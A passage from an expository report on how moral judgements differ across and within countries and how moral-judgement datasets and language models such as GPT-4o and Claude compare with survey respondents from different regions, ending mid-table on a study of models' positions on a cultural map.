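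Opinion also changes over time. The share of the British public who thought homosexuality justifiable rose from 12% in 1981 to 66% in 2022. That rise is nearly as large as today's gap between Britain and Nigeria. Acceptance of casual sex rose from 27% to 42% between 2018 and 2022 alone. But the share who would excuse dodging a bus or train fare stayed at about 2% over the four decades. A dataset from 2019 may therefore be out of date on sex, even for the country that produced it, while its judgements on petty cheating still hold.

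### How ten questions become a cultural map

The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel devised a cultural map that summarises such differences by giving each country a point on two axes. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, rebuilt the map in order to place AI models on it. They used principal component analysis, a method that condenses many correlated measurements into a few, and proceeded as follows:

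1. Take ten items from the survey. Eight are single questions: how happy people are, whether they trust others, whether they want more respect for authority, whether they have signed a petition, how important God is to them, how proud they are of their nationality, and whether homosexuality and abortion are justifiable. The other two are indexes. One compares goals such as free speech with goals such as order and stable prices, and the other compares independence with obedience as a quality to teach children.
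2. Average each item within each country, and drop countries that lack any of the ten. This left 88.
3. Standardise each average: subtract the mean of all countries and divide by the standard deviation between countries.
4. Multiply a country's ten standardised scores by ten weights and add them up. Choose the weights, with their squares summing to 1, so that the totals differ as much as possible between countries. The total is the first component.
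5. Find a second set of weights in the same way, on the condition that the new totals are uncorrelated with the first.
6. Rescale both totals to match the published map: *x* = 1.81 × first component + 0.38, and *y* = 1.61 × second component − 0.01.

Step 3 puts all the items on the same scale. For example, answers on homosexuality in the World Values Survey (2023) average about 1.3 out of 10 in Jordan and about 8.0 in Andorra. Figures in Mohammadi, Meijer and colleagues (2025), *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?*, imply a mean of about 3.7 across 55 countries and a standard deviation of about 2.1. Jordan therefore scores (1.3 − 3.7) ÷ 2.1 ≈ −1.1 and Andorra scores (8.0 − 3.7) ÷ 2.1 ≈ 2.0.

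In step 4, items that rise and fall together across countries, such as acceptance of homosexuality and of abortion, pull a country in the same direction.

The horizontal axis of the World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023) runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values, which stress tolerance, trust and taking part in public life. The vertical axis runs from traditional values, centred on religion, authority and national pride, to secular-rational ones. The *WVS Cultural Map* interprets self-expression as independence from obligations to relatives, though none of the ten survey items covers such obligations. It also describes humanity's shift towards secular-rational and self-expression values as an "emancipatory moral progression", a normative judgement that many people with traditional and survival values would reject.

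According to a summary on the website of KTH, a Swedish university, the two axes account for over 70% of the variation between countries in the ten items. The map doesn't show the remaining variation or anything the items don't cover. Only two of the items are about whether an act is justifiable, and none concerns theft, promises or manners, so two countries far apart on the map could still agree about most of the disputes on AITA.

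### Forty million decisions about a driverless car

In 2018 Edmond Awad and colleagues published the Moral Machine experiment, which collected some 40 million decisions from website visitors in 233 countries and territories. Each visitor saw a driverless car whose brakes had failed and chose which of two groups it should kill. The researchers varied nine features, such as the number of people, their age and sex, and whether they were crossing legally. Overall, visitors most strongly preferred to spare humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old.

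Awad and colleagues then measured the nine preferences in each of 130 countries and grouped countries with similar profiles. This produced three clusters:

- **Western:** North America and much of Europe
- **Eastern:** countries such as Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia
- **Southern:** mainly Latin America, with some countries under French influence

The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster than elsewhere, and the preference for humans over pets was weaker in the Southern one. The clusters differed in how strongly people held these preferences, but they did not hold opposite views about whether to save the young or the old.

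The participants were volunteers, and most of those who gave their details were college-educated men in their twenties or thirties. The experiment therefore compares fairly similar people in different countries and may miss differences between the wider populations. Participants also had to choose one group or the other. When Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray let people say that the car should treat both groups equally, most took that option for features such as sex and social status. Similarly, the workers who wrote Social Chemistry's rules could not answer "it depends".

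In 2020 Awad and colleagues published answers from 70,000 people in 42 countries to the trolley problem, in which someone can save five people from a runaway trolley at the cost of one life. In every country, more people approved of diverting the trolley onto a track with one person than of pushing someone in front of it. But the share who approved of each action differed between countries, so the majority's verdict could also differ.

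### Moral foundations and norms of cooperation

People in different populations may also divide up morality differently. When Elizabeth Iurino and Gerard Saucier tested the original Moral Foundations Questionnaire in 27 countries, the answers did not fit its five foundations well. Mohammad Atari and colleagues published a revised version in 2023, after studies in 25 populations. They split fairness into equality (everyone gets the same) and proportionality (people get what they have earned).

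Suppose two sisters inherit a shop where only one of them has worked. Someone who cares about equality would divide it in half, while someone who cares about proportionality would give more to the sister who worked there. Both could call their answer fair. Social Chemistry's moral-foundation labels include only one for fairness, so they would not show the difference.

Atari and colleagues also found that the links between foundations vary across populations, so the foundation most closely tied to all the others in one population may be less central in another. Their largest study had about 3,900 participants in 19 countries, or roughly 200 per country, which is enough to test a questionnaire but too few for a reliable national average.

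The best-known evidence for moral universals comes from anthropologists' accounts. In 2019 Oliver Scott Curry, Daniel Mullins and Harvey Whitehouse searched such accounts of 60 societies for seven kinds of cooperative behaviour: helping relatives, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed goods fairly and respecting other people's property. People judged the behaviour good in 961 of the 962 cases where the text showed a judgement. The exception was in Chuuk, Micronesia, where people admired someone who stole openly for the courage it took.

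This is strong evidence that the seven behaviours count as good in very different places. But the researchers did not find evidence of all seven in every society, and they relied on what anthropologists had chosen to write down. The study also doesn't show which duty people put first when duties conflict. Two societies that approve of both family loyalty and fairness can still disagree about whether a manager should hire a cousin over a better-qualified stranger.

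### Variation within countries

National averages hide disagreement among a country's own people. To compare the two kinds of difference, researchers divide the total variance of people's answers, a measure of how spread out they are, into a part between countries and a part within them:

share between countries = variance between ÷ (variance between + average variance within)

On homosexuality, the between-country variance that Mohammadi and colleagues report is equivalent to about 4.2 on the ten-point scale. The variance within countries is only about 1.1 in Jordan, where nine in ten people chose "never justifiable", but 7.3 in Andorra. Americans are also divided. In the World Values Survey (2024) data for the United States, 17% chose "never justifiable", another 17% chose 5, and close to half chose 8 or more. If the average variance within countries is about 6, then roughly 40% of the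 variation lies between countries (4.2 ÷ 10.2). This is a rough estimate, but even if the within-country average were 8, the between-country share would be about a third.

That is exceptionally high. For stealing, the between-country variance is only about 0.3. If the average variance within countries is 2, the between-country share of the total is 0.3 ÷ 2.3, or 13%. In 2016 Vas Taras, Piers Steel and Bradley Kirkman reviewed several hundred studies of cultural values, such as individualism and deference to authority, and found that about 80% of the variation was within countries. In the 21-country study of offensive comments, the between-country share was even smaller, at under 4%.

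Phrases such as "Western values" are misleading on many questions. Even within the United Kingdom, 74% of non-religious people consider homosexuality justifiable, compared with 55% of religious people. The share among people aged 65 and over in the UK is 50%, close to the 48% for France as a whole. The share also varies by region, from 49% in Northern Ireland to 65% in England.

*Aligned but Flattened* (Zhang, Xu and Zhang, 2026) used a sample of wave 7 answers from 14 countries, and only about half of those answers matched the most common choice.

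### Which verdicts would change with the judges

If moral judgements differ between countries more on some questions than on others, the effect of a dataset's skew depends on what its stories are about. The table sorts typical content by how much verdicts are likely to vary between countries.

| Content | Evidence | Likely variation |
|---|---|---|
| Stealing, violence | WVS: national averages have a standard deviation of about 0.6 points out of 10 | Small |
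| Affairs | Pew: at least half condemn them in all 25 countries, and over 90% in some | Moderate |
| Divorce | WVS: from 5% (Nigeria) to 79% (Sweden) call it justifiable | Large |
| Homosexuality, sex before marriage | WVS: standard deviation of about 2.1 points | Very large |
| Religion | Pew: countries divide over whether morality requires belief in God | Large |
| Duty to parents | An older WVS question on respecting parents whatever their faults | Probably large |
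| Cutting off parents | No direct cross-national data | Probably large |
| Manners | Ratings of everyday behaviour in 33 countries | Moderate to large, depending on the rule |

The first row may make agreement look stronger than it is. The word "stealing" implies that the taking was wrong, so people who all condemn stealing can still disagree about whether picking apples from a neighbour's overhanging branch counts. Wording can also matter a lot in questions about domestic violence. Answers to the WVS item on a man beating his wife vary almost as little between countries as answers to the one on stealing. But in the Demographic and Health Surveys, which cover households in poorer countries, interviewers ask whether a husband is justified in hitting his wife for particular reasons, such as arguing with him or neglecting the children. In Mali and Guinea, more than half of women have accepted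 at least one reason.

*The Global God Divide* (Salazar, 2020) reports that a median of 45% of people across 34 countries said belief in God is necessary to be moral. Few AITA readers are likely to agree, since about two-thirds of those surveyed were atheists or agnostics. A more religious group of judges could therefore reach a different verdict on a post about refusing to attend a nephew's baptism.

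There is less evidence on family duty, and it is older. Early waves of the WVS included a question on whether people must always love and respect their parents, or whether parents have to earn it. Inglehart and Wayne Baker reported in 2000 that people in societies with traditional values were more likely to say "always". They would probably judge someone who stops speaking to a difficult mother more harshly than AITA's voters do, but this is an inference from a general question. Testing it would require a survey that describes the mother's conduct.

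The main evidence on manners is a 2011 study by Michele Gelfand and colleagues, who asked 6,823 people in 33 countries how appropriate it is to do things such as eat, sing or argue in settings such as a bank, a library or a funeral. Some countries, including Pakistan and Malaysia, had much stricter norms than others, such as Ukraine and the Netherlands. The study supports the expectation that verdicts on rudeness will vary, but it does not cover most of what AITA's users complain about, such as a guest who brings her own food to a dinner party.

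The evidence on how far moral judgement differs between populations is strongest for sex, abortion and crime, and much weaker for the family quarrels and everyday slights that fill AITA. ETHICS excludes highly sexual and political posts, so it leaves out some of the best-measured disputes. For much of what remains, nobody has asked representative samples in different countries to judge the same stories.

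### What the surveys miss

Some of the measured differences come from language. The World Values Survey requires each national team to translate the English questionnaire into every language spoken by at least 15% of the population, so speakers of smaller languages may have to answer in a second language. Translation can also affect answers, since a word for "justifiable" that is closer to "excusable" would probably attract more agreement. Even the English wording varies in Pew Research Center's *Topline questionnaire* (2026), which gave Americans the option "morally wrong" and respondents elsewhere "morally unacceptable".

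People may also hide their views. Nigerian law punishes gay sex with long prison sentences, so a Nigerian who accepts homosexuality has good reason not to tell an interviewer. WVS rules require interviewers to avoid any pressure towards untruthful answers, but they can't guarantee honest ones. In more liberal countries, people may hide disapproval instead. In an experiment published in 2017, Katherine Coffman and colleagues found that the share of Americans who objected to having an openly gay manager rose from 16% to 27% when the method concealed each person's answer. Both kinds of concealment make the gap between Nigeria and Germany look larger than it is, but the gap is so wide that they are unlikely to explain most of it.

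For its 25-country survey, Pew telephoned people in Canada, Japan, South Korea and most of the European countries, but interviewed them in person in countries such as India, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria (Cooperman, 2026, *In 25-Country Survey, Americans Especially Likely To View Fellow Citizens as Morally Bad*). If people are less candid face to face, part of the difference between these groups of countries could come from the interview method.

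Many people are missing from the survey data. Wave 7 of the WVS covers only four countries in sub-Saharan Africa: Ethiopia, Kenya, Nigeria and Zimbabwe. Some countries that are covered lack data on particular questions. King's College London gives figures for Egypt on abortion and divorce, but none on homosexuality. Missing answers can also distort the averages. Mohammadi and colleagues replaced them with 0 on a scale that starts at 1, which makes a country where many people declined to answer look more disapproving than it is.

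## Whose judgements the labels and the models match

To find out who agrees with the labels in Social Chemistry, researchers have to ask people from different countries to judge the dataset's own items. Surveys can show that Nigerians and Americans disagree about divorce, but not which of them would agree with a particular label. In *NLPositionality*, Santy, Liang and colleagues (2023) collected such judgements for 300 items to test representation by agreement, meaning how well the labels match the judgements of different groups.

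### Re-judging 300 items from Social Chemistry

The participants were 612 volunteers on LabintheWild, a website where people take part in experiments to learn something about themselves. The researchers advertised the study as "Could you live with an AI and its morals?" Each volunteer rated up to 25 short descriptions of actions, such as "telling a woman what to do", on a five-point scale from very bad to very good. Together they gave 11,294 ratings.

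Santy and colleagues grouped the volunteers into the World Values Survey's cultural regions, based on the country where they had lived longest. For each region, they averaged the ratings of each item and correlated these averages with Social Chemistry's labels. The correlation was 0.76 for English-speaking countries, 0.75 for the Confucian region (which includes China, Japan and South Korea) and 0.73 for the Baltic states, but only 0.54 for the African-Islamic region and 0.45 for Latin America.

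Santy and colleagues also compared volunteers by age, schooling and other traits. Correlations were highest for people in their twenties (0.74), people with a college education (0.74) and white Americans (0.73). They conclude that the dataset matches Western, white, college-educated and younger people best, much like the workers who labelled it.

"Western" describes the regional results only loosely. Protestant Europe, which includes Germany and Sweden, scored 0.65 and Catholic Europe 0.64, about the same as West and South Asia at 0.63. All three scored well below the Confucian region.

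The results also describe only the contested part of the dataset. For the 300 items, the researchers picked rules that Social Chemistry's annotators had guessed about half of people would agree with, because these seemed most likely to divide the volunteers. Every region would probably match the labels more closely on easier items, such as stealing from a friend.

After each answer, volunteers saw how an AI system and other people from their country had judged the same item, which may have influenced their later answers. The correlations also don't reflect any difference in overall severity.

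### How much of the gap is noise?

Volunteers from English-speaking countries gave 8,289 ratings, about 28 for each of the 300 items, while those from Latin America gave 281, about one per item. So few ratings give a noisy average, which lowers the correlation, as in Pei and Jurgens's study.

The size of this effect depends on how well two people from the same region agree. If single ratings have a reliability of *ρ*, the standard formulas for an average of *k* ratings are:

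reliability of the average = *kρ* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*)

observed correlation = true correlation × √reliability

Suppose *ρ* is 0.4 in both regions, and that both regions' true opinions correlate with the labels at 0.78.

- With 28 ratings per item, the reliability is 0.95 and the observed correlation is 0.78 × 0.97 ≈ 0.76.
- With one rating per item, the reliability is 0.40 and the observed correlation is 0.78 × 0.63 ≈ 0.49.

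Two regions that agreed equally well with the dataset would therefore appear far apart, with a gap almost as large as the published one between English-speaking countries and Latin America.

This example probably overstates the problem, because the Latin American ratings don't seem to have been spread over all 300 items. The paper reports a p-value for each correlation, and that value depends on the size of the correlation and the number of items. The Latin American p-value suggests about 55 items, with about five ratings each. As expected, the same calculation gives 300 items for English-speaking countries and 24 for people over 80, who gave 24 ratings.

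With five ratings per item, the formulas predict an observed correlation of 0.68 instead of 0.49. Noise would then explain only part of Latin America's low score.

The table applies the correction to every region, using the agreement that Santy and colleagues measured among each region's volunteers. The last two columns are estimates.

| Region | Ratings | Published correlation | Items behind it | Correlation corrected for noise |
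|---|---|---|---|---|
| English-speaking | 8,289 | 0.76 | 300 | 0.77 |
| Confucian | 528 | 0.75 | 85 | 0.83 |
| Baltic | 140 | 0.73 | 40 | 0.87 |
| Protestant Europe | 706 | 0.65 | 125 | 0.71 |
| Catholic Europe | 452 | 0.64 | 85 | 0.78 |
| West and South Asia | 413 | 0.63 | 90 | 0.73 |
| Orthodox Europe | 426 | 0.56 | 85 | 0.64 |
| African-Islamic | 316 | 0.54 | 65 | 0.73 |
| Latin American | 281 | 0.45 | 55 | 0.53 |

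The correction almost closes the gap between the English-speaking and African-Islamic regions. African-Islamic volunteers agreed with one another so little that even perfect labels could not have matched their averages closely. This low agreement is not surprising, since the region includes countries as different as Albania and Indonesia.

Noise can't explain all the differences between regions. The Baltic states supplied the fewest ratings, so noise should have given them one of the lowest correlations, but they had one of the highest. Latin America's correlation also stays low after the correction, though that figure is unstable. When the researchers instead sorted people by where they lived at the time, the published correlation rose to 0.54, and the corrected one would be about 0.67.

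These regional results depend on very few people. The average volunteer rated about 18 items, so the Baltic ratings came from perhaps eight people and the Latin American ones from perhaps fifteen. All of them had come across an English-language website and chosen to take a test about AI, so the few Baltic volunteers could easily share a taste for American internet forums.

The difference between white and Black American volunteers shrinks in the same way. White volunteers' ratings correlated with the labels at 0.73 and Black volunteers' at 0.61, but white volunteers gave nearly seven times as many ratings. After correction, the correlations are about 0.76 and 0.74.

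The evidence for a gap by language is stronger. The correlation was 0.76 for native English speakers and 0.62 for everyone else, and the second figure is based on more than 2,000 ratings. The corrected figures are about 0.77 and 0.67. Part of the difference may come from the wording of the items, since someone who learned English at school may miss the tone of a phrase that a native speaker finds rude.

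### What models answer for themselves

Santy and colleagues also compared the volunteers' ratings with the answers of two AI models. The first, Delphi, was trained mostly on Social Chemistry. Its answers correlated at 0.61 with the ratings from English-speaking countries, at 0.57 to 0.60 with those from five other regions, and at 0.72 with those from the Baltic states. At least on these items, mostly American labels had not made Delphi much closer to English speakers than to people in Orthodox Europe or South Asia.

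The other model, GPT-4, showed a more familiar pattern, scoring 0.74 for English-speaking countries and 0.47 for both the African-Islamic and Latin American regions. But it also scored 0.74 for the Confucian region, and it matched Muslim volunteers (0.72) about as well as Christian ones (0.73).

In 2023 Shibani Santurkar and colleagues put 1,498 questions from Pew's American polls to nine language models and compared the answers with those of 60 demographic groups. Models that developers had adjusted with human ratings leaned towards the views of liberal, well-educated and wealthier Americans. One OpenAI model gave Joe Biden an approval rating of over 99%, higher than any group of Americans gave him.

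Esin Durmus and colleagues, also in 2023, extended the comparison to other countries with 2,556 questions from Pew's global surveys and the World Values Survey. By default, their model's answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. Mohammad Atari and colleagues that year compared GPT's answers to World Values Survey questions with those of people in 65 countries. GPT's answers were less similar to those of people in countries culturally more distant from the United States, with a correlation of −0.70 between cultural distance and similarity to GPT.

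In 2024, Yan Tao and colleagues put the cultural map's ten questions to five OpenAI models and placed each model on the map among 107 countries and territories. All five were near the English-speaking and Protestant European countries. GPT-4o was about 0.2 units from Finland and 4.1 from Jordan. Few of the questions concern particular acts, so the results are better evidence about a model's general outlook than about how it would judge a family quarrel.

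These studies agree on the broad direction, but they tested models that developers have since replaced, and most used multiple-choice questions about politics and religion. Studies from 2025 and 2026 use newer models, questions more specifically about morality, or both.

### What models think other people believe

A model that expresses Western views can still accurately describe what people in Morocco think. Several recent studies test this ability instead of the views the model expresses.

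The largest study compares models' guesses with the answers of 90,802 people in 48 countries. Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues (2026) report in a summary, *Do AI Systems Accurately Estimate Moral Diversity Around the Globe?*, that the models were more accurate about Western societies and least accurate about the Middle East. The full study appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2026, and Dolan (2026) describes its design in *Scientists tested AI's moral compass*.

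The participants had taken a moral foundations questionnaire, which covered care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers weighted the answers to match each country's population by age and sex. They then asked several versions of GPT how the average person in each country would answer the same questions. They repeated each query ten times and collected 103,680 responses. They ran similar tests on Meta's Llama models and Google's Gemini Pro.

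They measured the overall error for a country as the Euclidean distance between the six estimated scores and the six real ones. For instance, if a model is off by 0.5 points on purity and 0.2 points on each of the other five, the distance is √(0.5² + 5 × 0.2²) ≈ 0.67.

According to the abstract of *Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models*, the GPT models tended to overestimate how much people care about harm and underestimate how much they care about purity. They also overestimated the general level of moral concern in countries such as the United States, Canada and Australia, and underestimated it in countries such as Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. Dolan reports that the distances were largest for the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa.

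Two further tests support the finding. In the first, the researchers collected new answers from 4,666 people in nine non-English-speaking countries and questioned the models in the local languages, including Arabic and Urdu. The models still underestimated moral concern outside the West. They also underestimated it in the second test, which used data from 63 countries and replaced moral foundations with seven kinds of cooperation.

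Part of the error may come from how people answer questionnaires. In some countries, people are more inclined to agree with any statement they are given, which raises their scores on all six values. A model that didn't account for this habit would seem to underestimate their moral concern, even if it represented their values accurately. The habit doesn't easily explain why the models' estimates were too high for care and too low for purity, so it is unlikely to be the only cause. The participants also answered online, and may have been more educated and more connected to the rest of the world than other people in their countries. If so, the models' errors about the wider population could be even larger.

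*EvalMORAAL* (2025) gives a more favourable picture. It compares 20 models' ratings of moral topics with survey results for named countries. The results come from the World Values Survey (19 topics in 55 countries) and Pew (eight topics in 39 countries). The best models' ratings correlated with the World Values Survey at about 0.90, but the average correlation was higher for Western regions (0.82) than for the rest (0.61).

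The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because a model can get a high correlation by putting the ratings in the right order. Suppose people in a country rate three acts at 4, 6 and 8 on a ten-point scale, and a model predicts 2, 4 and 6. The correlation is perfect, but every prediction is two points too low. A model can also get a high correlation by reproducing well-known facts, such as that almost everyone condemns stealing and that Swedes accept homosexuality more readily than Nigerians do. Such facts help less with the moral foundations questionnaire, which covers more abstract values.

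### Which Americans the models resemble

Galarnyk, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?*, looked for differences within one country. They used the 400 rules of thumb from Social Chemistry that were each labelled by 50 workers, and obtained the demographic details of the 100 workers involved. They then asked 11 models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, what share of people would probably agree with each rule, a question the workers had also answered. The five options ran from under 1% to over 90%.

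For each demographic group, the researchers took the most common answer to each rule and counted how many options away from it each model's answer was. They report that models were generally closest to younger and richer workers. Nine of the 11 were closest to people aged 18 to 29, and the other two to people in their thirties. Eight were closest to those earning $75,000 to $100,000, but the other three were closest to those earning under $30,000. All 11 were closest to people who had never married and had no children.

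The last two results add little to the first, because young people are less likely to be married or to have children. Group size may also have mattered, as it did with the volunteers on LabintheWild. Chance has less effect on the most common answer in a large group, so a model will tend to be closer to that answer. Of the 100 workers, 56 had never married, 64 had no children and 62 had a degree, and the models usually came closest to these groups.

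Group size doesn't explain the results for age or income. There were more workers in their thirties (38) than in their twenties or younger (26), and only about 15 in the higher-income group that most models resembled. But only half the workers labelled each rule, so the most common answer in that higher-income group was based on seven or eight people's labels. The paper reports no significance tests for these comparisons.

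The workers also agreed with one another no more than chance would predict (−0.03), so they had almost no shared idea of which rules were popular. The models agreed with one another slightly more, at 0.11 to 0.16. When people within a group disagree this much, a model's closeness to that group is weak evidence of whose morals it has. Answering the question also requires guessing public opinion, so a model could be a good judge of what Americans think without sharing any of their views.

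### Advice on ten personal dilemmas

Many people ask chatbots what to do about a parent, a marriage or a boss. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, tested such advice from Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in an April 2026 audit. The ten dilemmas resembled posts on AITA. In one, an eldest child has a job offer abroad while ageing parents need help at home. In another, a newly married woman's husband and both families want her to give up her career.

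The audit covered ten countries. The models received each dilemma in English or the local language, with or without a sentence naming the user's country, and gave 840 answers in total. Two other AI models scored every answer from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist). Jeripity Venkata then subtracted a benchmark, or anchor, from the scores. The anchor was calculated from the World Values Survey and was meant to show how individualist people in each country are on the dilemma's topic.

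On average, the advice scored 0.76 points above the anchors. The gap was largest for Nigeria (1.85), followed by India (0.82). Japan was the only country with a negative gap (−0.43), which the paper attributes to models relying on an outdated stereotype of the Japanese as deferential and group-minded.

The anchors have a serious fault. Each relies on one item from the World Values Survey, and most of the item numbers in the paper belong to other questions. The table compares the audit's descriptions with the survey's own list for wave 7.

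| Item | What the audit takes it to measure | What it asks about |
|---|---|---|
| Q45 | Acceptance of divorce | Whether greater respect for authority would be a good thing |
| Q71 | Attitudes to authority | Confidence in the government |
| Q75 | Gender roles | Confidence in universities |
| Q31 | Obedience | Whether men make better business executives than women |
| Q6 | Importance of religion | Importance of religion |

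The anchors themselves suggest that the numbers are not just misprints with the right data behind them. The audit's anchor for divorce is 3.67 for South Korea and 1.53 for Brazil, which would make South Koreans far more accepting. In the King's College London figures, however, 41% of Brazilians consider divorce justifiable, compared with 11% of South Koreans. Japan has the highest possible anchor, 5.00, which fits the question about authority, since 80.6% of Japanese respondents told the World Values Survey that greater respect for authority would be a bad thing.

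If so, the audit judged advice about an arranged marriage against people's views on authority, and advice about questioning a doctor against their confidence in the government. China has the lowest possible anchor on the second topic, probably because so many Chinese respondents say they have confidence in their government. Confidence in the government is weak evidence of whether a Chinese patient would want a second medical opinion.

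The scale of the anchors is also a problem. According to the paper, an anchor of 5.00 means a country's average is at the very end of the item's scale. For Japan, that would require every respondent to have called greater respect for authority a bad thing. More likely, the calculation rescaled the country averages so that the highest became 5 and the lowest became 1. An anchor would then show only where a country stands relative to others, so subtracting it from the individualism score of a piece of advice would not give a meaningful gap.

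The scores for the advice are more useful because they don't depend on the anchors. Averaged over the prompt versions, they were about 4.2 for the United States and Germany, 3.9 for Nigeria, 3.7 for Japan and 3.0 for India. The models gave fairly individualist advice nearly everywhere, but adjusted it a good deal for Indian users. Advice to Japanese users was also on the individualist side of the scale, and looks collectivist only when compared with an anchor that averages about 4.1.

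Even these scores call for caution, because the AI judges knew each user's country and may have expected different advice for a Nigerian than for a German. Some dilemmas also favour one answer for reasons unrelated to individualism. In one, a person has had severe anxiety for almost a year, a doctor has recommended therapy and the family objects. A model that recommends therapy will probably get an individualist score, but a Nigerian doctor who gave the same advice might get one too.

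The audit shows that three widely used models often put the user's wishes first. It doesn't measure how far their advice differs from what people in Nigeria, India or Japan would say, because nobody asked people there about these dilemmas.

### Models and AITA's judges

Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) did have human verdicts on the same cases in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, though only from AITA. They collected 22,451 posts from the second half of 2024 and their replies, and kept the verdicts that clearly cleared or condemned the poster.

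AITA threads may have been in the models' training data, so the researchers tried to disguise the posts. They had GPT-4o-mini rewrite each one without the forum's jargon, then asked it three times whether the rewritten post seemed to come from AITA. They kept only the 7.2% of posts that it never identified as coming from the forum. This left 1,618 dilemmas with 51,776 human judgements, or 32 per dilemma. The filter also removed the material most typical of the forum, so the remaining stories may not be a fair sample of what people post there.

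The researchers asked each model for a verdict as many times as there were human judgements, with settings that allow its answers to vary. They compared the model's share of "acceptable" verdicts with the human share. If 60% of commenters judged the poster's behaviour acceptable and a model did so 90% of the time, the gap would be 30 percentage points.

GPT models had an average gap of about 25 points, and the Claude models had a gap of about 28 or more. A panel combining all ten models' answers had the smallest gap, at 22 points. When nearly all commenters agreed, the models gave similar answers. On the most divisive dilemmas, the gap rose to about 34 points for GPT models and 30 for the panel. On these dilemmas, models often gave the same verdict almost every time, usually "acceptable".

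Much of this rise would appear even if a model always sided with the majority. Such a model would miss by five points where commenters split 95 to 5, and by 45 points where they split 55 to 45. GPT's gap on the closest cases is 34 points, which is smaller than that. The rise therefore shows that a model's repeated answers vary less than the answers of 32 different people, which would also be true of one commenter who answered 32 times. It isn't evidence that models and AITA's users have different moral views on hard cases.

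This is still a problem if the model is supposed to represent the forum. Someone who asks AITA about a divisive quarrel will find people on both sides, while someone who asks a chatbot will usually get one verdict and may assume that most people share it.

The reasons that models gave also differed from people's, and this arithmetic doesn't explain the difference. Russo and colleagues used another AI model to pick out the values mentioned in each explanation, and five annotators helped to sort them into 60 types. The ten most common values made up 81.6% of mentions by models but only 35.2% of those by people. Autonomy accounted for 22.3% of the models' mentions, compared with 5.5% of the commenters'. Nine of the top ten values were the same for both, so the models mostly used values that were already common on AITA, but relied on them much more heavily.

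Some of the difference may be stylistic, since commenters write in many different ways, often with jokes or personal stories, while models tend to reuse the same polite phrases. But the emphasis on autonomy is consistent with the individualist advice in the audit. On this measure, the models emphasise personal choice even more than AITA's users, who are themselves mostly American, young and liberal.

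The researchers also tested whether demographics could explain the mismatch. They told models to answer as Reddit users of particular ages and sexes, in the forum's known proportions. The gap was 29 points, no better than with the plain question. It fell to eight points when they gave the models sets of values drawn from commenters' explanations on the same topic. This is a good way to make a model imitate AITA's disagreements, but it requires a large collection of people's reasons, which nobody has for most of the world's populations.

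### Where the results conflict

The studies disagree most about Latin America and East Asia. Durmus and colleagues found that a model's answers were relatively close to those of some South American countries, but Santy and colleagues found that Latin Americans matched GPT-4 least, tied with the African-Islamic region. The result from Santy and colleagues comes from about fifteen volunteers, so the one from Durmus and colleagues deserves more weight, though it mixes moral questions with political ones. East Asians were as close to GPT-4 as English speakers were in the LabintheWild data, but they are much further from OpenAI's models on the cultural map, which uses broader questions.

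Findings are more consistent for the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa. Tao and colleagues measured the models' own answers and Zewail and colleagues measured the models' guesses about other people, but both teams found some of the largest distances there. The main exception is GPT-4's close match with Muslim volunteers. GPT-4 matched people from the African-Islamic region much less closely, so many of those volunteers may have lived in Western countries.

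Results on politics also vary. Santurkar and colleagues found that models adjusted with human ratings leaned liberal. But *AI Psychometrics* (2024) reports that on the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, a range of older models put more emphasis on authority, loyalty and purity than politically moderate Americans did, a pattern more typical of conservatives. Differences in the models and in how they were questioned may both have contributed to the conflicting results. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that even changing the option labels from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" can alter a model's moral choices.

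Some of the remaining conflict probably comes from the choice of topics. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual Large Language Models and cultural diversity*, found that models' judgements on personal and bioethical matters cluster around the values of WEIRD countries. The models' answers on breaches of civic duty hardly varied between countries and leaned towards enforcing the rules. The same model will therefore look more Western in a study mostly about abortion and divorce than in one about tax fraud.

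## Whether the measured skew is real and whether web data cause it

If relabelling two options can change a model's moral choice, some of the Western lean that researchers have measured may come from their questionnaires. Even a real lean might not come from web data, because post-training can also change a model's values.

### How steady a model's place on the cultural map is

Nguyen and Ahmad used their version of the cultural map to find out how much a model's position depends on the way researchers ask. In their August 2026 study, they put the map's ten questions to 12 models in 30 wordings. These combined three tones (neutral, friendly and combative) with ten descriptions of the respondent, such as an average person or a world citizen. They also repeated one wording ten times to see how much the answers vary by chance. For each model and question, they calculated:

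noise-to-signal ratio = (standard deviation across repeats + standard deviation across wordings) ÷ standard deviation between the models' average answers

A ratio above 1 means a model's own answers vary more than the models differ from one another. The ratio exceeded 1 in 49 of 117 model-question pairs. Three more pairs had no ratio because the model always refused to answer. The median ratio was 0.87, and the highest was 5.56, for AceGPT on abortion.

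The table gives each model's average position under the neutral tone. Higher numbers mean more self-expression in the third column and more secular-rational values in the fourth.

| Model | Developed in | Self-expression | Secular-rational | Questions with a ratio above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | United States | 3.66 | 0.18 | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-4o-mini | United States | 6.05 | −1.72 | 2 of 10 |
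| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | United States | 1.28 | 0.39 | 1 of 10 |
| Gemma2-2B | United States | 0.88 | 2.11 | 5 of 10 |
| Phi3-Mini | United States | 3.00 | −1.16 | 5 of 10 |
| Llama3.1-8B | United States | none | none | 4 of 8 |
| Mistral-7B | France | 3.66 | −1.51 | 4 of 10 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | China | 2.72 | 3.77 | 7 of 10 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | China | 1.81 | 3.96 | 0 of 10 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | China | 3.38 | −0.60 | 2 of 10 |
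| Yi-6B | China | 3.28 | 0.53 | 9 of 10 |
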